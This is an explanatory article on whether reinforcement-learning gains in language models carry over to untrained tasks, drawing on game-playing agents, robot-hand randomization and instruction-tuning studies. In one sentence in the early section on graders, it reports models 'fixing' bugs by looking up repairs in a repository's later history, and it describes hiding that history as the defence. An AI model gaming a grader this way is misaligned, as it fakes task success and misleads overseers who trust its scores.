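# Do gains from reinforcement learning carry over to untrained tasks, or must training environments keep multiplying?

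## The question, and how reinforcement learning on language models works

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the outcome and making the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models apply it after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the text in a very large collection of writing. Since late 2024 they have used it heavily, at first for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and by 2026 also for spreadsheets, web browsing, slides and email.

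For each kind of work a model practises, people have to build an environment, which includes a setting to practise in and a way to score the result. How much they must build depends on transfer, the change that training causes in performance on kinds of tasks it did not include. If a model that practises mathematics and code also gets better at bookkeeping and contract review, a few domains (groups of tasks that share subject matter and working methods) may be enough. If the improvement is mostly limited to the kinds of tasks it practised, each new kind of work needs its own environments, and the pace at which people can build them may limit progress.

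### Environment, task and grader

Barber and Denain consulted 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories for an early 2026 article for the research organisation Epoch AI, and one of their examples is a code repository with a failing test. Suppose the repository is a library for handling dates whose test for leap years fails. The environment is the setting in which the model acts: the operating system, the files, the commands it can run and what those commands do. The task is one objective inside that setting, made up of a prompt asking the model to fix the bug and a grader. The grader here is a script that runs the tests once the model has finished. It typically gives a 1 if the failing test now passes and the tests that passed before still do, and a 0 otherwise. For other work, the grader may compare an answer with a reference solution, or a second language model may mark the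 attempt against a rubric.

The harness is the software between the model and the environment that sets the model's prompts, tools, memory handling and control loop. Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands are harnesses for programming.

People in the field use "task" and "environment" loosely. A coding environment often holds a single task, because a repository takes little work to set up, while a replica of a spreadsheet program may hold hundreds. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, distinguish the two by the rules of interaction. A different goal, constraint, starting condition or success check makes a new task, while a new environment requires a change in the available actions, how the setting responds to them, what the agent sees or the feedback it gets. By that standard, a second repository used through the same terminal might be only a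 new task, although a developer who packages each repository separately would count it as a new environment. Two papers that each report a thousand environments may therefore differ greatly in how varied those environments are.

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented language model, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for training against such checks. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a reward model that imitates people's preferences. RLVR replaces the reward model with a verification function. This function has to be hard to exploit, because models have "fixed" bugs by looking up the repair in later versions of the repository. For this reason, *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a system for training coding agents, hides the repository's history while the model works.

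### One training step

A widely used training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The current model attempts the same task several times, and since it samples its words at random, the attempts differ. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used 16, and studies of agents often use eight. The grader scores each attempt. The training program then computes an advantage, which expresses how well an attempt did compared with the others in its group:

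advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts at the leap-year bug pass, the scores are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing attempt gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero.

The update changes the model's weights to make the tokens (word fragments) it wrote in passing attempts more likely in their context and those in failing attempts less likely, in proportion to the advantage. Text that the model did not write, such as the output of a command, serves only as context. To keep the update small, the original method uses clipping, which removes the incentive to move probabilities beyond a set margin in one update, and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.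 An earlier algorithm, PPO, needs a second network, often as large as the model, to estimate the expected score. GRPO uses the group's average instead.

The size of the advantages depends on how many attempts succeed:

| Passes out of eight | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
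| 8 | 0 | none |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to tasks that the model almost always or almost never solves, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. When all attempts at a task succeed or all fail, every score equals the mean, so the task provides no training signal.

Tasks that the model always solves or never solves provide no training signal, and they are common. When Du and colleagues screened a pool of coding tasks with four trials each, the model never solved 72.7% of them and always solved 13.4%. Training on a random sample from that pool did not change performance on other tasks, whereas training on the same number of tasks of suitable difficulty improved it. Even the selected tasks became less useful during training. With the OpenHands harness, the share of groups of attempts that provided no signal rose from 44.7%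 in the first pass through the data to 51.4% in the last. Developers would therefore need new tasks even if skills carried over perfectly, so demand for new tasks is not in itself a sign of weak transfer.

When each attempt receives a single final score, GRPO also gives every token in that attempt the same advantage. A successful attempt may contain both a generally useful habit, such as reproducing a bug before editing the code, and the command syntax of one particular tool, and the update makes both more likely.

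### From mathematics to office work

Reinforcement learning requires a way to grade answers, but the tasks need not be mathematical. Barber and Denain date the current wave to OpenAI's o1, a late-2024 model trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* described a training method that used rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic. Mathematics was a convenient place to start because most problems need only a question and a correct answer, with no files or applications.

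By early 2026, the people Barber and Denain consulted saw office work, such as filing an expense report, building a pivot table or updating customer records, as a major area of growth. One founder said that math tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other abilities. *GLM-5* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, describes environments for real software issues, terminal work and slide making, including a grader that checks the rendered layout of slides. *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses one framework to train separate agents for software engineering, web browsing and personal-assistant work such as email and calendars. Supplying such environments has become an industry, and contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter.

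### Four degrees of novelty

A claim that a trained model "generalizes" means little unless we know what was new in the test. After training on the leap-year bug, the model might face another bug in the same date library (a new task in the same environment), a bug in a library it has never worked on (a new environment in the same domain), or a set of accounts to reconcile (a new domain). The test might also use a new harness, with different tools and a different way of calling them, whether the work itself is new or familiar.

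*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can carry over well to harder tasks in the same environment but much less to other environments. The researchers trained small language models in one of five text environments: an online shop, a search-based quiz, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world. Training a model with 7 billion parameters only on the shop's easy tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. When they trained the same starting model in one environment and tested it in the other four, the average gain was 3.4 points. Most pairs of environments differ in subject as well as interface, so this average reflects a change of domain as well as of environment. More carried over when the tasks were similar. Training on the search quiz added 18.5 points in the shop, where the model also has to search.

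Gains can carry over to new environments within one domain. Du and colleagues excluded all the repositories in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, from their training set, and the model's success rate on the benchmark still rose from 64.0% to 70.4% with the OpenHands agent framework. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* that much of the reported evidence for generalization also involves closely related tasks, like shopping on one website after practising on another. In their preliminary runs, scores rose in the training domain but fell in unseen environments.

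Most of a gain can also disappear when the harness changes. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) describes a model that learned everyday assistant tasks through a light harness, ZeroClaw, first by imitating a stronger model and then by reinforcement learning. On the same benchmark, it improved by 13.5 points with ZeroClaw but by only 3.3 with OpenClaw and 4.6 with Codex. Du and colleagues found that a coding model, KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev, scored 3.4 points above its starting model in Claude Code but 0.4 points below it in OpenHands, though they could not isolate the cause. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that training with one fixed harness often teaches a model to solve tasks only under that harness's conventions, and its remedy is to vary the harness during training.

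### Held-in gain, held-out gain and the transfer ratio

Three quantities make such results comparable. The held-in gain is the improvement over the starting model in the environments used for training. The held-out gain is the improvement in environments that training did not include. The transfer ratio divides one by the other:

transfer ratio = average held-out gain / average held-in gain

A ratio of 1 means that the model improves as much in new (held-out) environments as in those it trained in (held-in), and 0 means that it does not improve in new ones at all. For the 7-billion-parameter model of Xi and colleagues, gains over the five training runs averaged 41.5 points in held-in environments and 3.4 in held-out ones, a ratio of about 0.08. A negative ratio means that training lowered scores in new environments. For example, after training in the grid world, the same model's score in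 the shop fell from 28.6 to 10.3.

The ratio of held-out gain to held-in gain can mislead on its own. Training on the search quiz produced a held-in gain of 14.9 points and a held-out gain of 5.9, a ratio of 0.40. Training in the household environment produced gains of 65.4 and 3.1, a ratio of 0.05. The first ratio is eight times the second, but the held-out gain is less than twice as large. Most of the difference between the ratios comes from the held-in gains, since household scores rose from 27 to 92 and quiz scores only from 31 to 46.

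The comparison must also hold the harness constant. Before any training, the starting model in *OpenForgeRL* scored 32.5 with the ZeroClaw harness and 11.4 with OpenClaw, a larger difference than the training made.

### The two positions

Almost everyone agrees that some skill carries over to untrained tasks. People disagree about how far it carries over, and therefore about how much adding another training environment would help.

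The case for a small set of domains is that pretraining already supplies knowledge of subjects such as law, accounting and chemistry, and that models mainly lack problem-solving methods. These include working through a long problem, checking intermediate results and abandoning an approach that fails, and a model can learn them wherever answers are easy to grade. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a model trained with rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic raised its score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. Without worked solutions to imitate, it began to reason at greater length and to check and revise its steps. It also did very well on graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. If models mainly lack problem-solving methods, and those methods are much the same in every field, then training environments for every profession are unnecessary.

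Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, holds a broader version of this view. He expects strong transfer, but only after varied training. He compares reinforcement learning with early pretraining. In his account, GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of literary text and generalized poorly, while GPT-2 learned from a wide sample of the web and could continue patterns it had never seen, such as a list of house sizes and prices. Developers would therefore need varied environments for the model to generalize from, but not one for every skill.

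The opposing view is that a model's competence is tied to the rules it was trained under. Zhang and colleagues argue that more attempts and more tasks under the same rules deepen that competence but leave an agent brittle when the interface, the environment's behaviour or the feedback changes. On this view, an agent learns to work out new rules only by training in many environments whose rules differ, so developers must keep widening the range of environments. *DeepSeek-R1* also supports this side, attributing the model's limited performance in writing and open-domain question answering to the narrow focus of its training.

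In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel put a related objection to Amodei, which he presented as a paraphrase of the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton. The objection is that a system that learned as people do would not need purpose-built environments to master Excel, PowerPoint or a web browser. Developers build these environments, which on this argument suggests that the models lack a core ability to learn and that practice on one application helps too little with the next.

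## How many training levels game-playing agents need before they handle new ones

Researchers who trained agents on video games faced the problem of transfer before developers of language models did. By 2018, agents trained with reinforcement learning played some games better than people, but the usual benchmarks tested them on the same levels they had practised on. A high score could therefore mean that an agent had learned the game or only that it had memorized which buttons to press and when. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) observed in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that agents that had mastered ten levels of a game often failed on the eleventh.

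Measuring how many training levels an agent needs takes far more levels than a designer can draw by hand. Researchers solved this with procedural generation, in which a program builds each level from a starting number called the seed. The seed determines where the program puts platforms, gaps and enemies, so the same seed always produces the same level. An experimenter can train an agent on exactly 500 seeds, test it on others, and be sure it has never seen the test levels.

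All levels of such a game share the same controls, physics and objective. New levels are therefore new tasks in one environment by Zhang and colleagues' standard, which makes them the mildest kind of novelty an agent can face. Agents still needed to train on thousands of levels before they could handle new ones.

### CoinRun and Procgen

In CoinRun, a game built by Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, a character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills it. The researchers trained agents on eight sets of levels, ranging in size from 100 to 16,000, and on an unbounded set that supplied a new level in every episode, about two million in all. Every agent trained for 256 million time steps, so agents with more levels played each one less often. The researchers ran the whole experiment with a basic three-layer neural network and again with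 a deeper one. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, with gaps computed before rounding.

| Training levels | Three-layer network: training levels | New levels | Gap | Deeper network: training levels | New levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 27.3 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 23.2 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 |
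| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unbounded | 90.9 | 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks solved nearly all of those levels and about two thirds of new ones. The result on new levels is less impressive than it sounds, because an agent that could not see the screen earned half of the maximum reward in a significantly harder version of CoinRun that the same group released later.

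The number of levels needed to close the gap depended on the network. The deeper one came within two points at 4,000 levels, while the three-layer one needed about 16,000. The number also depended on the game. In a maze game where the agent saw only the squares around it and had to remember where it had been, the deeper network with a memory component still had a gap of almost 12 points at 16,000 mazes. The gap fell below one point only at 64,000.

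Cobbe and colleagues also tried to shrink the gap without adding levels, training the deeper network on 500 levels. They borrowed regularization methods from image recognition that discourage a network from fitting the details of its training data. Penalizing large weights, covering random patches of the screen with coloured blocks and normalizing the signals inside the network all helped. Making the agent's behaviour more random helped more than any of these, whether by sometimes replacing its chosen action with a random one or by rewarding it for varying its choices. Combining three of the regularization methods was only slightly better than using one, which suggests that they fix much the same problem.

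Because results from one game might not hold for others, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, built Procgen, a set of 16 games with procedurally generated levels that includes CoinRun, mazes and shooters. They trained a separate agent for each game on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game, agents trained on small sets did much better on those levels than on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels.

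In many of the games, scores on the training levels also rose as the training set grew, once it passed a certain size. In supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, more data usually makes the training set harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the difference to the mix of difficulties in a large set. Easy levels give an agent its first rewards, and what it learns there helps with harder levels it could not have solved by trial and error alone. Variety can therefore help even a developer who cares only about the training tasks.

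Another Procgen experiment shows how misleading a training score can be. The researchers gave agents a fixed sequence of levels, in which finishing one led to the next and any failure ended the episode. This setup resembles the older Atari benchmark. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels. Shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

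Larger networks did better on new levels in Procgen too. When Cobbe and colleagues made the deeper network two and four times as wide, which multiplies the number of parameters by about four and sixteen, it learned faster and scored higher on new levels. The basic three-layer network almost completely failed to train. The number of levels needed therefore depends on the network and the game.

### Levels as samples from a distribution

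More levels narrow the gap because they reduce sampling error. A level generator defines a probability distribution over levels, and a training set is a random sample from it. Suppose an agent, fixed before the sample is drawn, solves 80% of all the levels the generator can produce. Its score on a sample of n levels will differ from 80% by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / n). That is 4 percentage points for 100 levels and 2 points for 400, so quadrupling the number of levels halves the standard deviation.

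Training complicates this, because the agent is not fixed in advance. The training program searches among many possible policies for one that scores well on the sample, and some policies score well there by luck, for instance by memorizing the levels. If the search covers K policies and scores lie between 0 and 1, a standard result (Hoeffding's inequality, applied to all K policies at once) says that with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of them satisfies

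training score − expected score on new levels ≤ √( (ln K + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

With a million policies and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 9 points for 1,000 levels and 4.6 points for 4,000. The limit increases with the number of policies and is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of levels.

A neural network can represent so many policies that this formula gives no useful number for it, and the square root of the number of levels is only a rough guide to how the gap shrinks in practice. In CoinRun, the three-layer network's gap halved as expected between 1,000 and 4,000 levels, from 23.2 points to 11.8. But it fell by less than a third between 100 and 1,000 levels, when it should have shrunk by a factor of about three, and it shrank sevenfold instead of halving between 4,000 and 16,000. A likely reason is that a network can memorize a small set of levels, but once the set is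 large enough, it can score well in training only by learning to play the game in general.

The deeper network's result also contradicts a simple reading of the formula, by which extra capacity should make memorizing easier and widen the gap. The gap depends on which policy training finds, and training the deeper network more readily produced one that worked everywhere. *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) develops a theory of the gap specific to reinforcement learning and tests it on 500 CoinRun levels, using an agent trained on an unbounded set of levels as the standard for comparison.

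### Levels from another distribution

The whole argument assumes that the test levels come from the same generator as the training levels. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reviews tests in which an agent meets something new without further training, and sorts them by how the test relates to the training set. An experimenter can test on the training levels (as the Atari benchmark did), on new levels from the same distribution (as in CoinRun and Procgen), or on levels from a different distribution. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), which reports on a Procgen competition, calls a change in the distribution "domain shift" and deliberately leaves it aside. Domain shift is the important case for deciding whether developers must keep building environments.

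CoinRun shows why training on more levels from the same generator may not teach an agent to pursue the coin. The coin is always at the far right, so a policy that heads for the coin and one that just runs right while dodging obstacles would earn the same reward on every level the generator can make. No number of these levels can distinguish the two policies. If someone moves the coin to the middle of the level and lets the agent jump over it, the first policy succeeds and the second fails.

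The score on a new kind of level can be split into parts:

score on the new kind = training score − sampling gap − shift gap

The sampling gap is the drop in an agent's performance from its training levels to new levels of the same kind, and it shrinks as the number of training levels grows. The shift gap is the further drop from those new levels to levels of a different kind. It may be large, small or negative, and the sampling argument gives no reason to expect it to shrink as training levels are added.

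The number of training levels helps predict how an agent will do on new levels of the same game, but predicting how it will do on new games requires counting the games it trained on. By that count, 10,000 levels of CoinRun are a sample of one. Likewise, a language model that trains on thousands of purchases in a single simulated shop has learned from only one example of software. This fits the finding of Xi and colleagues that most of the gain from training in one environment did not carry over to others.

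### Widening the distribution: OpenAI's robot hand

If the target lies outside the training distribution, one remedy is to widen the distribution until it covers the target. Roboticists had a practical reason to try this. Training on a real robot is slow and wears it out, while a simulator never matches the real machine exactly. In domain randomization, the experimenter varies the simulator's friction, gravity, object sizes, delays, lighting and so on, in the hope that the real world will be just one more variation. (Researchers have since tried a similar approach with language agents, by varying the text they read.)

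Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated the choice of how much to vary. Their method starts from a single simulation, calibrated to the real hand. It repeatedly sets one property, say friction, to the edge of its current range and measures how well the policy copes there. If the average result is above an upper threshold, the range widens by one step, and if it is below a lower threshold, the range narrows. The task space here is a continuous set of physical conditions, so the researchers measured its width instead of counting levels:

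width = average over all properties of ln(upper limit − lower limit)

The control policy trained only in simulation, so the real hand was the held-out test. Most comparisons used a simpler task than the cube, in which the hand turned a block to a series of requested orientations. The score is the number of successes in a row per trial, up to 50, averaged over ten trials on the real hand.

| Training conditions | Width | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real hand |
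|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand | −0.35 at most | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, small | −0.88 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium | −0.14 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 0.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, extra large | 0.31 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, largest | 0.39 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

Scores on the real hand rise with the width of the ranges, but the policies with wider ranges had mostly trained for longer too. The hand-set ranges and the "large" automatic ones allow a fairer comparison, because those two policies had the same training time and settings. They scored about the same in simulation. On the real hand, the policy with the automatic ranges averaged 13.3 successes and the other averaged 2.7, although the automatic ranges were only about 1.6 times as wide on geometric average. Ten trials is a small sample, but the difference is well beyond the standard errors of 3.6 and 1.1.

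Randomization had an even clearer effect on the network that located the cube from camera images. This network learned from labelled examples instead of rewards. Randomization raised its error in judging the cube's orientation from 4 to 6.5 degrees in simulation, but cut it from 129 to 7.8 degrees in reality.

More variety slowed training. When Akkaya and colleagues trained policies from scratch on fixed ranges, wider ranges took longer to learn. The method that widened the ranges gradually was much faster than training on any of the fixed ones.

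The robot hand later solved a Rubik's cube, after the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice. One manual skill carried over from many simulated versions of a task to the real version, while ordinary software worked out which faces to turn. The experimenters also had to know in advance roughly how the simulator and the real hand might differ, so that they could vary the right properties in simulation.

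### XLand and AdA: generating the rules as well

DeepMind tried to vary the game itself. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) built XLand, a simulated 3D world in which a program generates both the terrain and each player's goal. A goal combines simple conditions about being near something, being on it, seeing it or holding it, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. Terrain of nine by nine tiles allows more than 10^16 layouts, and the conditions combine into more than 10^37 two-player games. Each agent in the final generation played only a tiny part of this, roughly 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 3.4 million distinct tasks, according to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021).

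The researchers kept 11,746 generated tasks out of training, and the best agent earned some reward in 95% of them. The rest were impossible even for a person. Earning some reward is a lenient measure, because an agent only has to meet its goal for one of 900 time steps. A stricter measure compares the agent with the best mix of earlier agents on each game. By that measure, its median score was 112%, and it scored at least 82% on nine tenths of the games.

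All those tasks came from the same family as the training tasks. A better test was a set of 42 tasks that the researchers designed by hand, many of them very rare or impossible in the training distribution. They included hide and seek and capture the flag, both of which the agent could play. In one task the target stood on a ledge with no ramp, which never happened in training. The agent threw objects about until a slab came to rest against the ledge, then froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. DeepMind cautions that such behaviour often looks accidental, though it occurred consistently.

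The agent's failures matched the limits of its training worlds quite closely. Those worlds had no inescapable pits, and the agent fell in when a task put one between it and its target. It also could not build several ramps in a row. When another player was programmed to follow it, the agent did not discover that it could lead that player to the required spot.

A little extra training fixed some of these problems. Stooke and colleagues trained the agent for another 30 minutes on each of a selection of the hand-designed tasks. Its average score rose from 39% of the theoretical maximum to 77%, and it learned to lead the other player in an easy version of the following task. An agent trained from scratch for the same 30 minutes scored 9% and earned no reward on most of the tasks. Broad training was therefore more useful as a starting point than the agent's initial scores on new tasks would suggest.

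XLand's rules of physics never changed. For a successor agent named AdA, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) added rules that vary between tasks in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. In one task, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might replace both with a purple cube. In another, the same pair might do something else, and the rules could be partly or wholly hidden. This allows more than 10^40 possible tasks. They would count as new environments by the standard of Zhang and colleagues because the setting responds differently in each, although the controls and the view stay the same.

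AdA could not know a task's hidden rules beforehand, so it had to learn how to discover them. During training, it played each task up to six times in a row and kept its memory between attempts. Its weights stayed fixed in testing, so it could improve only by using what it remembered. It did better with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 new generated tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as fast per attempt as human players, though the players complained of lag that may have lowered their scores.

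AdA still benefited from more tasks at numbers far beyond those in CoinRun. Bauer and colleagues compared a pool of 200 million tasks (4,000 worlds times 50,000 games) with one of 25 billion (50,000 times 500,000). Agents of the same size scored higher on new tasks after training on the larger pool, and the larger of two models gained more from the extra tasks. Task complexity also mattered, because in pools of equal size, low complexity could limit the gains from a larger model.

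AdA again failed where its training tasks gave it little practice. It could not solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, although people could. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, even among 10^40 tasks. Showing AdA a demonstration of a task often helped, but early tests with human demonstrations confirmed that demonstrations could not make up for what the training tasks lacked.

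*Kinetix* (2024) applied the approach to physical control, using tens of millions of generated two-dimensional tasks that ranged from walking robots to simple video games. The trained agent could solve some human-designed tasks it had never seen, and training it further on a chosen task worked better than training a new agent from scratch. XLand showed the same pattern, but the tasks in Kinetix look much less alike.

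### Starting from a pretrained model

The agents in CoinRun, Procgen and XLand started with random weights, so they had to learn from the training levels alone how to recognize objects, move, and connect their actions with the reward. They needed thousands of levels partly to learn these basics. A language model has already learned much of this in pretraining, so the figure of 10,000 levels for a simple platform game is a poor guide to how many environments a language model needs.

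Game research has also moved in this direction. *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) describes a DeepMind agent for 3D virtual worlds that is built on Gemini, Google's pretrained model, and can act in games it did not train on. An XLand agent receives its goal as a formula made from a fixed set of conditions, so its goals are limited to what those conditions can express. An agent built on a language model can take instructions in ordinary language, including words that never came up in its game training.

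A CoinRun agent that solves a new level must have learned the skill from its training levels, because it had no other source. But a language model that succeeds in unfamiliar software may owe that ability to pretraining rather than reinforcement learning, so the held-out gain counts only improvement over the starting model. The sampling argument still applies to that gain, because even a large number of tasks from a few environments is a small sample of environments.

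Language-model developers also lack the tool that made new environments easy to produce in the game experiments. A new seed gives a new CoinRun level with very little effort, and XLand's program generates new games as easily as new terrain. No comparable generator covers the variety of real office software, with its different menus, file formats and conventions. A program can fill one simulated spreadsheet with endless different figures, but this only adds tasks within the same environment.

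## How performance on new tasks grows with the number of instruction-tuning tasks

Language researchers could draw on hundreds of existing datasets for translation, summarization, question answering and similar tasks. From 2021, several groups used these datasets instead of generated game levels to run much the same kind of experiment. They started with a pretrained model, trained it on some types of task, held out others, and varied the number of types used in training.

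Instruction tuning is supervised. Each training example contains an instruction, an input and the correct answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce that answer. For instance, a dataset of labelled film reviews becomes thousands of prompts to classify a review as positive or negative, each paired with the right label. The test uses a kind of task absent from training, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

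In this literature, a "task" is a type of job with its own instruction and often thousands of examples. A task is therefore comparable to a game, and an example to one of its levels. But the tasks differ less in form than games do, because in all of them the model reads some text and writes one answer.

### From seven clusters to 1,800 tasks

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters by task type. They tuned a 137-billion-parameter Google model and called the tuned version FLAN. To test it on one cluster, they tuned a separate copy only on other clusters, so a copy tested on whether one sentence follows from another had not been tuned on any dataset of that kind. When neither model was given examples in the prompt, FLAN outperformed the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

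The researchers set aside three clusters of tasks for testing and trained on one to seven of the others. The average score on the test clusters rose with each added training cluster except sentiment analysis, and it was still rising at seven.

Tuning improved only the larger models, those with 68 and 137 billion parameters, on held-out tasks. It made models with 8 billion or fewer worse, perhaps because learning about 40 tasks used up their capacity. But Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, tuned a family of models called T0 on a similar mixture and saw gains even at 3 billion parameters. They suggest that a different pretraining method and more varied prompts explain the difference. They also compared training on 39, 49 and 55 datasets. The median score rose at both steps on all five held-out datasets, but little can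 be inferred about the shape of the curve from three points so close together.

A much wider range comes from Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, who collected 1,616 tasks of 76 types and held out 12 types, containing 154 tasks. They trained models on up to 757 English tasks and scored the answers by their overlap with reference texts, on a scale of 0 to 100. The score on held-out tasks grew log-linearly:

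score = a + b × log₂(number of training tasks)

Each doubling of the number of tasks adds the same number of points. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 48.4 with 128 tasks and 54.3 with all 757, a gain of about 2.3 points per doubling. On this curve, one more task adds about six times as much at 128 tasks as at 757, and the next 2.3 points would take another 757 tasks. The curve is a straight line on a logarithmic axis but looks nearly flat on an ordinary one. Whether it has flattened in practice depends on whether the gain from another task is worth the cost of adding it.

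More tasks could also substitute for a larger model. A model with about a quarter of the parameters scored 48.0 after training on all 757 tasks, almost the same as the larger model trained on 128 tasks.

Google's Flan-PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from 2022, was instruction-tuned on a collection of 1,836 tasks. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained five sizes of a smaller model, T5, on random subsets of that collection, from eight tasks up to all of them. They tested the models on MMLU, a held-out set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Scores again rose log-linearly with the number of tasks, and only the smallest model peaked before the full collection.

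By contrast, scores on eight test tasks that were included in every training run peaked at about 200 total training tasks and then declined, though larger models peaked later and declined less. A developer who needed the model only for a fixed list of tasks would therefore have stopped at a few hundred, while one who wanted it to handle unfamiliar tasks had reason to keep adding more.

The number of tasks is a crude measure of variety. Longpre and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter model on different collections. It scored 35.6 on MMLU after training on Super-NaturalInstructions, which has over 1,500 tasks, 41.4 after the original FLAN collection, which has only 62, and 50.3 after their full collection. The scores differ partly because Super-NaturalInstructions can draw several narrow tasks from one dataset, and the collections also word their prompts differently. One very easy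 way to add useful variety was to reverse tasks, so that the model might receive an answer and have to write the question. Without these reversed tasks, the full collection's score fell from 50.3 to 41.7. Longpre and colleagues warn that going beyond 1,800 tasks may not bring further gains unless developers also attend to diversity and quality.

*OPT-IML* (Iyer, Lin and colleagues, 2022) measured performance separately on new tasks of familiar and unfamiliar types. As the number of training tasks grew from 16 to 1,024, a 30-billion-parameter model improved on both, while its scores on tasks in the training set stayed about the same. When the training set widened from 4 categories to 93, scores rose on prompts that contained only an instruction but tended to fall on prompts that also contained worked examples. The four starting categories already held 673 tasks, so this experiment began at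 a point where adding tasks brought smaller gains.

### More tasks or more examples of each

Adding more examples of the same tasks helped much less. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, performance on held-out tasks stopped improving at 64 examples per training task, although the average task in the collection has about 3,100. Iyer and colleagues weighted each dataset in the training mix by its number of examples, up to a cap. Lowering the cap from 4,096 to 128 made little difference.

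Wei and colleagues tested variety within clusters by keeping the number of clusters at seven and changing their contents. Using up to four datasets per cluster instead of one improved scores on held-out tasks by almost 10%. Wording the instructions for each dataset in ten ways instead of one had very little effect. Additional wordings did help T0, whose prompts varied more in length and style.

These results are for tasks outside the training set. A model may keep improving on a task it is trained on long after further training has stopped helping on other tasks.

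Broad tuning also made later training more efficient. When Longpre and colleagues trained models on single tasks, those that had already been instruction-tuned learned faster and scored higher than those that had not. XLand's agents showed the same advantage. Even when broad training does not make a model good at a new task, it may reduce the training material developers need for it.

### Thresholds in two controlled experiments

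Collections of real datasets are messy, and nobody knows how much of each task was already in a model's pretraining data. Two research groups avoided both problems by training small transformers, the type of network behind language models, from random weights on artificial tasks.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used linear regression. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w, which turns an input x (also eight numbers) into an output:

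y = w · x + noise

The model receives up to 16 pairs of x and y and predicts each y from the pairs before it. The training set contains M different values of w, and the test uses new ones.

A model can solve the training tasks in two ways. It can memorize the M versions and average them, weighting each by how well it fits the pairs so far. The weight is proportional to exp(−E / 2σ²), where E is the version's total squared error on those pairs and σ² is the noise variance. This is the best possible method on the training tasks, but it fails on new ones when M is small. The model can instead use ridge regression, a standard statistical method that calculates w directly from the pairs and works for any w.

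With up to about 64 tasks, the trained models behaved as if they had memorized the list. As the number of tasks grew beyond that, their predictions gradually approached ridge regression. The threshold appeared when the model was trained on more examples of each task. Below roughly 16,000 tasks, the extra examples pushed the model towards the memorized list and made it worse on new tasks. Above roughly 33,000, they pushed it towards ridge regression and made it better on new tasks, even though memorizing would have given a lower training error. Whether more examples per task help or harm can thus depend on the number of tasks.

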